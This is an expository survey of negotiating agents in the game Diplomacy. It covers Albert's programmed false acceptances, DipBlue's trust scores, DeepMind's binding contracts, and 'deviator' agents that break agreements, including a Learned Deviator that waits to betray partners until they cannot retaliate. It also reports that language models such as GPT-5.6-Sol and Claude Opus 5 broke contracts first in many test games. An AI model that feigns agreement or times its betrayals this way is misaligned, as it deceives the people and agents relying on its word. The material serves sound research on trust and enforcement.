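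Agreements about relationships are less exact. The specification describes its definitions of terms such as peace as vague, so each programmer has to supply a more precise one. In *Coding Press* (2013), his notes on Albert, van Hal writes that the other player breaks the peace by moving or retreating into a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres, or by supporting a unit into one. Some neighbouring provinces also count, such as Wales when Albert plays England. A bot that used a different definition could keep an agreement in good faith, and Albert could still treat it as broken. An alliance was looser still, because Albert did not treat it as broken even if the ally never helped.

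A formal language also limits invented stories, but how far depends on the tokens. In the 2010 version, level 10 includes FCT, which states that an arrangement is true. Germany could send this to Austria:

`SND (AUS) (FCT (ALY (RUS TUR) VSS (AUS)))`

Germany's message tells Austria that Russia and Turkey are allied against it, and this may be a lie. At the level of this message, Germany can't describe how it learned of the plot or quote a Turkish message. At level 120 it can forward such a message, but DAIDE warns that nothing guarantees that a forwarded message is genuine. A formal language alone doesn't prevent false reports about other players, so a designer who wants to prevent them has to leave out these message types.

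A fixed vocabulary keeps out emotional appeals only if its designers leave them out. *Developing intelligent bots for the Diplomacy game* (Polberg, Paprzycki and Ganzha, 2011) describes a rival language whose fifth level lets players say that they are very happy, happy, sad or angry. The paper's own bot, SillyNegoBot, negotiated at the first level, which lacks these messages, but it was designed to track what it believed other powers felt and why, for example that Germany was happy because Italy had offered peace.

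A false "yes" is much harder to remove. If players can propose orders and accept proposals, they can accept one without meaning to comply. Removing YES from the vocabulary would prevent this, but then no two players could make an agreement.

Albert shows that a program can deceive in a fixed vocabulary with a simple method. It starts each game with a random tendency to deceive. When a player it regards as an enemy makes a proposal, Albert works out its honest answer. If that answer is a rejection, Albert may change it to YES, depending on the tendency and another random number. According to Van Hal's notes, Albert was honest with allies and neutral players and did not yet make deceitful proposals of its own.

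Suppose Albert plays France and regards England as an enemy. England asks for support in the Ruhr, and Albert decides not to give it but replies YES. If England believes the reply, its attack fails and it may lose Belgium, as in the earlier example. England loses just as much as it would have if France had lied in a long, friendly letter, although a letter might have been more convincing.

This is a promise the speaker already intends to break, and the intention is unusually easy to establish in Albert's case because a programmer can point to the step in the code where the honest answer changes. SillyNegoBot had an even simpler mechanism, a true-or-false setting called `canLie`. With human players and neural networks, researchers have no such line to read, so they usually have to infer intentions from what the player says and does.

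At level 80 England could demand an explanation. France could then apologise, admit the earlier message without explaining, claim that its moves did not conflict with that message, or deny having sent it. England would know the denial was false because it had received the message, but a third player who heard both sides could not tell from the message alone which of them was lying. A larger vocabulary helps players hold one another to account but also gives them more ways to deceive.

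### DipGame and DipBlue's trust scores

If players can still accept deals falsely, a program needs a way to decide whose acceptances to believe. Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis built DipBlue to test such a method. It ran on DipGame, a platform Angela Fabregues and Carles Sierra created in 2009. DipGame used the DAIDE server to resolve orders but had its own negotiation language, the one with messages about emotions. At the first level of that language, a player could propose, accept or reject a deal, or withdraw from the conversation. Deals concerned peace, alliances or orders, and players were free to break them.

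DipBlue began each game by proposing peace to every player. It then asked the players at peace with it to join an alliance against the strongest power outside the group, and it chose a new target once that power was weak enough. It also asked allies to support its moves. When an ally asked it to give a unit a particular order, it agreed only if it rated that order above the one it had planned for the unit.

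To choose its orders, DipBlue combined the scores of several components, which its designers call advisers. If $v_i$ is the value that adviser $i$ gives to an order and $w_i$ is the adviser's weight, the order's total is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

For example, one adviser scored the position on the map, and another estimated whether a move would succeed. Some advisers multiplied the running total instead of adding to it. Two of them used trust.

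DipBlue gave every other player a trust ratio, which started at 1, and defined friction as its inverse:

$$\text{friction} = \frac{1}{\text{trust}}.$$

DipBlue's trust in a player fell when that player attacked it or broke an agreement, and rose when the player kept an agreement or was nearby and didn't attack. The changes were larger for players DipBlue currently trusted, so an ally's attack lowered the score more than the same attack by an enemy. High trust made DipBlue more likely to grant a player's requests and less likely to attack that player. If DipBlue simply multiplied the value of an attack by friction, the inverse of the trust ratio, an attack worth 10 would be worth 5 against a player with a trust ratio of 2, and 20 against a player with a ratio of 0.5.

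The scores could also lead DipBlue to break its own promises. It might accept a deal while relations were good, lose trust in the partner, and then give the deal a low value when choosing orders. This differs from Albert's false "yes", which was a lie from the start.

Ferreira and colleagues compared DipBlue with three simpler versions. NoPress could not negotiate or use trust. Slave accepted every request it could carry out. Naive proposed and evaluated deals but did not detect when others broke them. DumbBot, a simple program that does not negotiate, filled the other seats. The researchers ran 70 games with each line-up and measured average finishing position, where 1 is best, 7 is worst and 4 is an even result.

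| Programs tested, with DumbBots in the other seats | Result |
|---|---|
| NoPress | Average position 4.3 |
| DipBlue, with nobody to negotiate with | Average position 4.63 |
| Naive and Slave | Naive did slightly better than NoPress |
| DipBlue and Slave | DipBlue did better than Naive had done with Slave |
| DipBlue and Naive | DipBlue's best result; Naive did worse than NoPress |
| Two DipBlues | Better than NoPress, but worse than DipBlue with Naive |

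Trust reasoning seemed to worsen DipBlue's average finish by a third of a place when there was nobody to talk to. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that DipBlue became too aggressive towards neighbours who attacked it. But if finishing positions are spread evenly from first to seventh, chance alone would often produce a gap that small between two sets of 70 games.

Trust helped more when another program could negotiate. The comparison with Slave is the most useful, since Slave obeys both partners and the main difference is whether the partner has trust scores. The best result, against Naive, is harder to interpret because it combines the benefit of judging others with the benefit of betraying a partner that could neither detect betrayal nor respond to it. DipBlue gained less from betrayal when both partners kept track.

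The bots' results also depended heavily on which country they played. They won 0.36 percent of games with their weakest country and 44.5 percent with their strongest, while the range among people in tournaments was 7.23 to 15.8 percent. Countries were assigned at random and each line-up played 70 games, so a lucky draw could have affected the smaller differences.

The experiment suggests that memory can protect a player where a restricted vocabulary doesn't. DipBlue and Naive used the same messages, but only DipBlue changed its behaviour after a broken deal. But this protection came late, because DipBlue had to suffer or observe a breach before it could lower its trust.

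### D-Brane and negotiation that software enforces

Another approach separates negotiating a deal from deciding whether to break it. Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra's D-Brane does this with one component that negotiates and another that chooses orders. It runs on BANDANA, a framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate. Deals in BANDANA can commit players to particular orders or keep them out of particular provinces, in the current turn or a later one.

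De Jonge and other researchers used this software for a Diplomacy contest within the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Entrants wrote only the negotiating component. D-Brane's other component chose each agent's orders and kept to the deals the agent had confirmed. The agents' programming therefore made agreements binding, whereas DipBlue could break its own.

The organisers could also test the effect of negotiation itself by running the same order-choosing component without a negotiator. They found that no entry in 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than this silent version. ANAC's *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* lists four ranked agents for 2017, led by Frigate, which Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita wrote. The 2018 challenge had no winner, and Kawata and Fujita won in 2019.

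The entrants in the first two years had a precise language and did not have to guard against false acceptances, yet they gained little or nothing by negotiating. One reason is that a program still has to find a deal worth making. On the first turn, England and France have three units each, with roughly ten possible orders per unit, so there are about 900 ways to exchange one English order for one French order, most of which would help neither side. A useful deal has to leave both players better off than if they had made no deal, and the partner has to recognise that it does.

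Diplomat and DipBlue benefited more from negotiation, according to their designers, but their tests were easier or less controlled. Diplomat played a few seasons against people, and DipBlue's opponents were mostly simple bots that could not talk. Kramár and colleagues later studied the problem with much stronger players, using neural networks to estimate which agreements would benefit both sides.

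## Contracts that agents cannot break

To build agents that could find useful deals, Kramár and colleagues started with agents trained for no-press play using Anthony and colleagues' method. They left the neural networks unchanged and added procedures for proposing and signing contracts. In their first experiments, an agent that signed a contract always kept it.

### A contract as a limit on orders

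In a position $s$, player $i$ has a set $A_i(s)$ of legal actions, where one action is a complete set of orders for all of that player's units. A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair

$$D = (R_i, R_j), \qquad R_i \subseteq A_i(s), \quad R_j \subseteq A_j(s).$$

The set $R_i$ contains the actions that player $i$ may still take next turn, and $R_j$ does the same for player $j$. Any legal action outside these sets violates the contract.

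A contract can require some moves and forbid others. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), Red must move from Piedmont to Marseilles and may not move from the Ruhr to Burgundy, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. In the earlier example of England's attack on the Ruhr, $R_E$ could contain every set of English orders in which the army in Belgium attacks, and $R_F$ every set of French orders in which the army in Burgundy supports it. Both countries could use their other units as they liked. A stricter contract could leave each country a single action, which would settle the orders for all its units.

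Signing changes a player's policy. If $\pi_i(s,a)$ is the probability that player $i$ would normally choose action $a$, the restricted policy is

$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(s,a')} & \text{if } a \in R_i, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } a \notin R_i. \end{cases}$$

Forbidden actions get a probability of zero, and the formula scales up the others so that they again add up to one. Suppose France has a 20 percent chance of supporting England and keeping its fleet in Brest, a 10 percent chance of supporting England and moving the fleet, and a 70 percent chance of doing something else. The contract forbids everything in that 70 percent, including the surprise attack on Belgium. France now keeps its fleet in Brest 67 percent of the time and moves it 33 percent of the time, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

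The contract also changes what England expects. In the no-press example, France supported the attack in three of four simulations, which gave England an estimated 0.18 chance of winning if it attacked. With the contract, France supports the attack in every simulation, and the estimate rises to 0.20.

### Peace by mutual proposal

Kramár and colleagues tested two ways of reaching a contract. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one contract available, so they have no terms to negotiate. The contract takes effect if both propose it in the same turn.

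The contract was peace for one turn. A player breaks the peace if one of its units tries to enter a province that the other player occupies, enters or holds a supply centre that the other owns, or helps another unit do any of these things. Unlike DAIDE bots, all the agents share one definition of peace, and their code can check every possible action against it.

A peace contract would stop France from attacking England's army in Belgium, but it would not require France to support England in the Ruhr.

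To decide whether to propose peace, an agent uses an algorithm called Restriction Simulation Sampling. England would apply it to France as follows.

1. England draws many complete sets of orders for all seven players from their ordinary policies. It resolves the orders and averages its own estimated chance of winning in the resulting positions.
2. It goes back to the same samples and looks for English and French actions that would break the peace. It replaces only those, drawing again until it gets actions that comply.
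3. It resolves the revised orders and averages its own chance of winning again.
4. It proposes peace if the second average is higher than the first.

The two sets of samples should differ as little as possible because peace may have only a small effect. If the sets were unrelated, England might mistake a lucky draw of Turkish orders for a benefit of peace.

England and France each calculate only their own benefit from the contract, and since both have to propose it, they sign only if each expects to gain. The algorithm also assumes that no other pair will make peace that turn, which is often false but saves England from simulating every combination of treaties.

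A player can be at peace with several others at once. It may then take only the actions that every one of its contracts permits, which are those in the intersection of the contracts' sets $R_i$.

### Exact moves by offer and choice

The Propose-Choose protocol lets players bargain. Each player first offers one contract to each of the other six, then chooses one from all the contracts it has offered or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract.

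In practice, Kramár and colleagues loosened this a little. A player could also indicate that it would accept either its own offer or its partner's. If both players would accept either offer but preferred different ones, the program picked one at random.

These contracts specify one action for each side, $D = (\{a_i\}, \{a_j\})$, so signing settles all of a player's orders for the turn. Since each player can sign only one contract, seven players can make at most three, and at least one player is left out. England therefore has to compete with Germany and Italy for France's signature, and an offer that mostly benefits England will probably lose.

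To find offers that both sides would want, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the players' chances of winning under a contract, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without one, the solution is the contract that maximises

$$(d_1 - d_1^0)^+ \, (d_2 - d_2^0)^+.$$

The plus signs mean that a loss counts as zero, so a contract that hurts either player scores zero. The table gives an invented example.

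| | England's chance | France's chance | Gains over no deal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.14 | 0.10 | | |
| Contract A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Contract B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.0015 |

Both contracts give the two countries a combined chance of 0.32, but the solution picks B because it divides the gain more evenly. An agent that only added up the chances would have no reason to prefer either one, although France is much more likely to agree to B.

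The Nash solution never picks a contract if another available one is better for both players. It also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's success. Writing France's chances as percentages would multiply both products by 100, so B's would still be larger. If the available contracts are symmetric between the two players, the solution gives them equal chances.

The result depends heavily on the no-deal values, because a player with a good alternative can demand more. Suppose England could raise its chance to 0.16 by signing with Germany instead. Contract A would then score $0.04 \times 0.02 = 0.0008$ and contract B $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$. The solution would now be A, which is better for England, even though the two contracts are unchanged.

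A player's best alternative to a negotiated agreement is called its BATNA. The agents have to estimate this for every pair of players and find good contracts among far too many to check. They do both with an algorithm called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, which England, for example, would use to prepare an offer to France.

1. England draws many possible English and French actions from the two countries' policies. It scores each action by how much it would help both countries and keeps the best $K$ for each.
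2. It combines every English action it kept with every French one. This gives $K^2$ possible contracts, and England simulates each to estimate both countries' chances of winning.
3. It makes a first estimate of what happens without a deal. It picks the sampled action that is best for England and the one that is best for France, each chosen selfishly, and simulates the two together.
4. It revises this estimate to allow for deals with others. For every pair of players, it assumes that they would sign the contract with the highest Nash score. It then compares each player's no-deal value with the best deal that player could get elsewhere, and repeats the calculation with the new values.
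5. It offers France the contract with the highest Nash score under the revised values.

In the first step, England scores one of its own possible actions $c$ by

$$\hat Q_E(c) + \beta \, \frac{q_E^0}{q_F^0} \, \hat Q_F(c),$$

where $\hat Q_E$ and $\hat Q_F$ are the two countries' estimated chances of winning if England takes the action, and $q_E^0$ and $q_F^0$ are their chances without a deal. The fraction puts a strong and a weak country on the same scale. The number $\beta$, between zero and one, sets how much weight England gives to its partner's interests at this stage.

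The fourth step can cycle without settling. If Germany looks like France's best partner, Germany can demand better terms, which makes England look better, which then lowers what Germany can demand. The algorithm therefore moves the values only part of the way each time.

England scores every available contract using the same no-deal values. It finds the highest-scoring contract with each possible partner, then picks the partner whose contract is best for England. If no contract has a positive score, England takes the one it benefits from most among those the algorithm still estimates to be better than no deal.

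All the negotiators in these experiments use the same networks, which makes their task easier. England estimates France's chances with the same value function that France uses, so their estimates differ only because they draw different samples. A human player, or an agent with different training, might value the same contract differently and turn down an offer that England thought generous.

### What the negotiators gained, and from whom

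To measure the benefit of contracts, Kramár and colleagues filled $k$ of the seven seats with negotiators and the other $7-k$ with silent agents, for every $k$ from one to six, and compared win rates over 10,000 games. Both kinds of agent had the same networks and chose their orders by sampled best response, but only the negotiators could sign contracts.

A negotiator won up to 2.49 times as often as a silent agent under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, as one would expect, since a lone negotiator has nobody to sign a contract with.

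The protocols differed in their contracts as well as their procedures, so the gap between them doesn't show that offering and choosing is a better procedure than mutual proposal. A Peace contract only keeps two players from attacking each other, while a contract over exact moves can arrange a supported attack. Kramár and colleagues note that a different type of contract might have made Mutual Proposal more effective.

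Each negotiator also gains less than a ratio of 2.49 suggests. If the seven win rates add up to one and the ratio comes from games with six negotiators, each negotiator wins about 15.6 percent of games and the silent agent about 6.3 percent. An even share is 14.3 percent, so each negotiator has gained a little over one percentage point and the silent agent has lost eight. Under the same assumptions, the figures with peace contracts are about 15.1 and 9.7 percent.

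A contract that binds two agents makes each of them safer for the other, but it can make both more dangerous to third parties. Only one player can win, so any increase in the two signatories' combined chance of winning must come from the other five. In the invented example, either contract raises England and France's combined chance from 0.24 to 0.32 and lowers everyone else's from 0.76 to 0.68.

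No-press agents such as Diplodocus did well in games where nobody could talk, but an agent will probably lose much more often if it cannot negotiate and its rivals can.

The measured advantage of negotiating may be too large or too small. The silent agents predict each player's orders using networks trained on games without contracts, so their predictions don't account for two neighbours agreeing on a joint attack. Silent agents trained against negotiators might defend themselves better. But the negotiators' networks were trained on the same games, so they hadn't learned to reach positions where contracts are especially valuable. Kramár and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest developing playing and negotiating skills together.

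### The agents' own code as the enforcer

Bachrach and Kramár describe the negotiators as bound by their agreements, but only the agents' own programming binds them.

After an agent signs a contract over exact moves, its program submits the agreed orders without searching for anything better. After an agent makes peace, it searches as usual but considers only the permitted actions, and it assumes that its partner will do the same. The game itself would accept any legal order from either agent, so without the few lines of code that apply the restriction, agents could sign the same contracts and then break them.

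This arrangement works in the experiment because DeepMind wrote all seven agents. England can safely leave Belgium undefended because France runs the same code. A person or another company's agent could sign the same contract intending to ignore it. When agents come from different makers, something outside the parties' control has to enforce the contract.

Two years earlier, a DeepMind team that included two of the same researchers had put it in the game. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) used a much simpler game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins one point, and players who tie for first share it.

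If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of a point. Two players who give chips to each other get half a point each and leave the third with nothing. But each would do better by receiving chips and giving none. Three agents that learned independently always ended up throwing away all their chips.

Hughes and colleagues then let the agents offer contracts at every step. Each offer named a partner and an action for each of the two agents. When two offers matched, the game blocked every other action for both agents, so neither could break the contract even if its own program selected a different action. Two agents with this ability consistently shared the win and shut out a third that lacked it, much as an alliance in Diplomacy harms the player it excludes. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

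The team thought blocking actions was heavy-handed enforcement, and it also tried fines. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to do what it had promised. If it failed, it lost a full point, as much as it could earn by winning outright. This made learning harder. Early in training, agents broke contracts by accident, were fined and learned never to sign anything. The researchers had to push agents into signing randomly chosen contracts during training until the agents discovered that they could keep them. The agents eventually formed alliances, but they gave away fewer chips than when the game blocked other actions. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents still sometimes broke their contracts, so some of the old distrust remained.

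### Paying agents to cooperate

Blocking actions has another drawback, which *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) illustrates with a game called Cleanup. Agents earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. No selfish agent would sign a contract that made it clean while the others ate. A designer would also have to specify in advance which sequence of moves counts as cleaning.

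Their alternative is a contract that moves reward from one agent to another under stated conditions and leaves every action available. In Cleanup, one agent can offer to pay another for each piece of rubbish it removes. The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the contract in the table, a player who defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

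| What the players do | Points without the contract | Points with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Without the contract, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but the contract makes cooperating the better choice. Both would sign because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Nobody can break this kind of agreement, because it allows defecting and the payment follows automatically.

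Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in games where every agent can see the full state, contracts can ensure that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour at any point in the game. The proof assumes that one agent proposes a contract, that the contract takes effect only if all the others accept it, and that it can specify any payment up to a certain size for any state and combination of actions.

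The theorem does not guarantee a fair split of the gain. In the proof, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain, and the others are no better off than if they had refused. If two or more agents can make proposals, the highest total is no longer guaranteed either.

In experiments with two, four and eight learning agents, payment contracts raised total reward well above what selfish agents achieved without them in nearly every case. The exception was a harvesting game with two agents and plenty of room, where there was little conflict to resolve. In the three more complex games, which included Cleanup, agents trained with a method designed for contracts usually matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise total reward.

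Payments would not carry over easily to Diplomacy. A player can't hand over part of a victory, though it can give up a supply centre. The theorem would also be trivial there. If the players' chances of winning always add up to one, every outcome gives the group the same total, including one in which two players defeat the rest.

Payment contracts are at least easier to write than contracts over actions. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that the latter guarantee behaviour but are burdensome, because an agent has to work out which contracts it would accept for every joint action in every state. Kramár and colleagues handled the same problem by sampling.

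### Language models and enforceable contracts

Several teams have since let language models write their own contracts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four short games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. The models averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates).

The researchers then let every model propose a payment contract. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. The average rose to 0.80, the highest of the methods tested. Letting a third party act for the players gave 0.70, repeated play with the same partner gave 0.59, and two kinds of reputation system gave 0.32 and 0.23.

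The gains were very uneven. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same methods could help agents collude at other people's expense. Diplomacy is a better place to look for that kind of harm because it always has outsiders who could suffer from collusion, while their games have none.

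*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the wording of a contract matters by having pairs of identical models cross a small board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour, and each player starts with chips of only one of these colours, plus two green chips for the start and goal squares. The players can promise to cover each other's moves with their own chips, but without a contract they can break these promises. Across six models, they failed to cover 32 percent of the moves they had agreed to cover, either by choice or because they had run out of chips.

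In one version, the players talked freely about which squares each would pay for, and another model turned the result into a short piece of structured data. Once both players had accepted it, the game transferred the chips automatically. In another version, the conversation served as the contract. A judge model reread it every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move. If it did, the game transferred the chips.

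On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the structured contract, and only 46 percent when the conversation itself was the contract. Under both contracts, the players agreed to pay for about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. They still had to trade for the rest, but traded much less when the contract was in ordinary language, apparently because they thought the matter was already settled.

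This supports using a fixed vocabulary for the final agreement, even if the players negotiate in free text. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the models played each board only once per type of contract, and all of them were fairly old or small by the time the study appeared. On boards where only one player needed help, the structured contract raised that player's average reward by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player.

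*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without any enforcement. A customer and a supplier had a contract covering several weeks of payments and deliveries, and either could ignore it. The models were told to maximise their own profit, and their partner was a program that kept the contract for as long as they did.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Making contracts easier to keep didn't reduce the breaches. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models also earned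 less.

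## Contracts that can be broken, and agents that punish the breach

In Kramár and colleagues' first experiments, contracts held because every agent's program obeyed them. The second set of experiments used the same neural networks, two protocols and procedures for finding a deal, but allowed some agents, called deviators, to break contracts after agreeing to them. The researchers call agents that always keep their contracts Baseline Negotiators.

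### Two ways of breaking a contract

The Simple Deviator negotiates like a Baseline Negotiator, then chooses its orders as if there were no contract. It runs sampled best response over its ordinary policy and doesn't expect its partner to keep the contract either. It keeps the contract only if the orders it rates highest happen to comply.

The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply with their contract and looks for its own best orders on that assumption. For example, a Conditional Deviator playing France might sign a contract under which England attacks the Ruhr from Belgium and France supports the attack from Burgundy.

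1. France samples orders for the other six powers. It draws England's orders only from those the contract permits, so England's army tries to leave Belgium in every sample.
2. It draws candidate orders for itself from its ordinary policy, including some that may break the contract. It scores them against the samples and keeps the best, $c^*$.
3. It draws more candidates, this time only from the orders that all its contracts permit, and keeps the best of these, $c'^*$.
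4. It calculates what it would gain from a breach,

$$\phi = \hat Q_F(c^*) - \hat Q_F(c'^*),$$

where $\hat Q_F$ is France's estimated chance of winning. If $\phi$ is positive, France breaks the contract. Otherwise it keeps it.

With invented numbers, supporting England might give France a 0.12 chance of winning, and seizing Belgium with help from its army in Picardy might give it 0.17. Then $\phi$ is 0.05 and France takes Belgium. A Simple Deviator could easily miss this opportunity because it would simulate England's ordinary play, in which the attack looks less promising because the army often stays in Belgium with another unit supporting it. The Conditional Deviator can use the contract to predict where its partner will be exposed.

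Kramár and colleagues filled one to six seats with deviators and the rest with Baseline Negotiators, and compared win rates over 10,000 games. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the agents that kept their contracts, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. A single deviator that won three times as often as each of six Baseline Negotiators would win a third of its games, and each Baseline Negotiator would win a ninth.

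A deviator calculates whether it will comply only after it has signed, so its breaches are closer to abandoned promises than to planned lies like Albert's false "yes". England still loses Belgium, and the designers knew when they wrote the Conditional Deviator that it would break any contract it could profit from breaking.

### Recognising a breach

A player has to notice a breach before it can respond. With contracts this is easy, because England only has to check whether France's action $a_F$ is in the permitted set $R_F$. If the contract lists exact moves, England just compares two lists of orders. Promises in free text can't be checked this way, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used language models as judges to find and classify the promises in players' messages.

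The check covers only orders, not their results. If a German attack cancels the support that France ordered, France has still complied and England has no reason to retaliate. An agent that judged by results could fight France for the rest of the game over something Germany did.

A program can check a peace contract just as easily, but the contract allows hostile preparations. France can move armies up to England's border without breaking the peace. Since each contract lasts only one turn, France can then decline to renew it and attack without a breach.

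### Refusing further contracts, and retaliating

Kramár and colleagues designed two agents that behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

A Binary Negotiator stops dealing with the deviator. It makes no more offers to that player and accepts none.

A sanctioning agent also tries to lower the deviator's chance of winning. If $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning in the next position $s'$ and $V_j$ is the deviator's, it chooses the orders with the highest average value of

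$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s').$$

$\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to holding the deviator back. At $\alpha = 0$ it plays like a Baseline Negotiator, and as $\alpha$ grows very large it ignores its own chances. Kramár and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, so the agent values lowering the deviator's chance by one point as much as raising its own by one.

| Action | Agent's own chance of winning | Deviator's chance of winning | Score with $\alpha = 1$ |
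|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Y | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A Baseline Negotiator would choose X, but the sanctioning agent chooses Y because Y reduces the deviator's chance by 0.10 and the agent's own by only 0.03. It would make the same choice with any $\alpha$ above 0.3.

If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their chances. The new goal also affects which contracts it accepts. The agent never breaks a contract itself, and it reacts only to breaches of its own contracts, so if France breaks a contract with England, Germany goes on dealing with France as before.

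The team tested both defences against Conditional Deviators, again with one to six deviators in each game. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups won more often than the deviators. When there were only a few Binary Negotiators, deviators could still win more often. Sanctioning agents were a stronger defence. When they outnumbered the deviators, which requires at least four of the seven seats, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent.

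The number of defenders matters because each one responds only to breaches of its own contracts. A deviator that has betrayed six Binary Negotiators can't make another contract, so it is in the same position as the lone silent agent in the earlier experiment. That agent won only an estimated 6 percent of games against six negotiators that could agree on exact moves. A deviator with a single Binary Negotiator among its rivals can lose only one partner, because the other deviators don't respond to breaches and will still make contracts with it.

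Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, describe a similar problem in biology, where a rare punisher can barely change a population of free riders. In their model, cooperators do better by excluding free riders from the group's shared benefits, even when exclusion uses up some of their own payoff and sometimes fails. In Diplomacy, excluding the deviator was the weaker of the two defences. One likely reason is that a player with no partners still has its armies and supply centres, and can keep using whatever it gained from the breach.

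### A deviator that waits

The Conditional Deviator is easy to deter because it breaks a contract for even the slightest gain and so provokes retaliation early. A defender never signs another contract with an agent that has betrayed it, so a deviator can betray each partner only once per game. Kramár and colleagues built the Learned Deviator to better choose when to betray. It keeps all its contracts until a turn meets two conditions, then plays as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

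The first condition is that the gain from a breach, $\phi$, is above a threshold $t_\phi$. The second is that the other players' power to retaliate, $\psi$, is below a threshold $t_\psi$. If France is the Learned Deviator and England is the strongest of its current contract partners, then

$$\psi = \min(q_E,\; 1 - q_F - q_E),$$

where $q_F$ and $q_E$ are the two countries' estimated chances of winning if France breaks the contract. The invented positions below show how the measure works.

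| Position after the breach | France | England | Other five players | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open game | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| England nearly beaten | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| England far ahead | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the open game, England is strong enough to do France serious harm. The measure is low when England is nearly beaten, because England can't do much harm then. It is also low when England is far ahead, even though England is at its most powerful. France is then the only serious rival left, so England already has every reason to hold France back, and France loses little by giving it another reason.

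The agent "learned" only these two thresholds. The team ran a grid search, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair of values against six sanctioning agents to find the pair that won most often. The best pair gave these results.

| | Mutual Proposal (peace) | Propose-Choose (exact moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
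| Share of games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

The figures in the last row are ratios of win rates. If the seven players' win rates add up to one, the Learned Deviator wins about 14.5 percent of games with peace contracts and each sanctioning agent wins about 14.3 percent, a difference of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. With exact moves, the difference is about half that. Chance can easily shift one player's win rate by 0.2 points over 40,000 games. Picking the best of many settings also tends to overstate that setting's performance, so the real advantage may be even smaller.

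The deviator wins about 53 percent of games with a breach, compared with an even share of 14.3 percent, but the difference can't all be attributed to the breach. The agent waits for positions in which the gain is large and its partners can do little about it, and it was probably already winning many of those games.

The percentage of contracts kept understates the importance of rare breaches. Under Propose-Choose, a player can sign at most one contract per turn, so a player that broke only one contract in a 100-turn game, at the decisive moment, could still have kept 99 percent. An average of 99.7 percent means about one breach in every 333 contracts.

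### Why the breaches come late

Retaliation is possible only while the game continues. A player that loses Belgium to a French breach on turn 10 can spend the rest of the game punishing France, but if the breach wins France the game, nobody can respond.

*Vote-Left* (2026) proves a version of this for The Traitors, a game in which a majority of players try to identify and vote out a hidden minority. The paper proposes a public voting rule, with everyone voting against any player who breaks it. As long as enough players remain, the offender is certain to be voted out the next day, unless the game ends first. The threat of later punishment can't deter a player whose breach would decide the game.

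A similar exception appears in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which studies a variant of Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming. For a simplified board and a game of fixed length, the paper proves that if the plan is for everyone to disarm in the same year, no player gains by refusing, because the others can punish the refusal severely enough to outweigh any benefit. The proof covers every year except the one two steps before the end.

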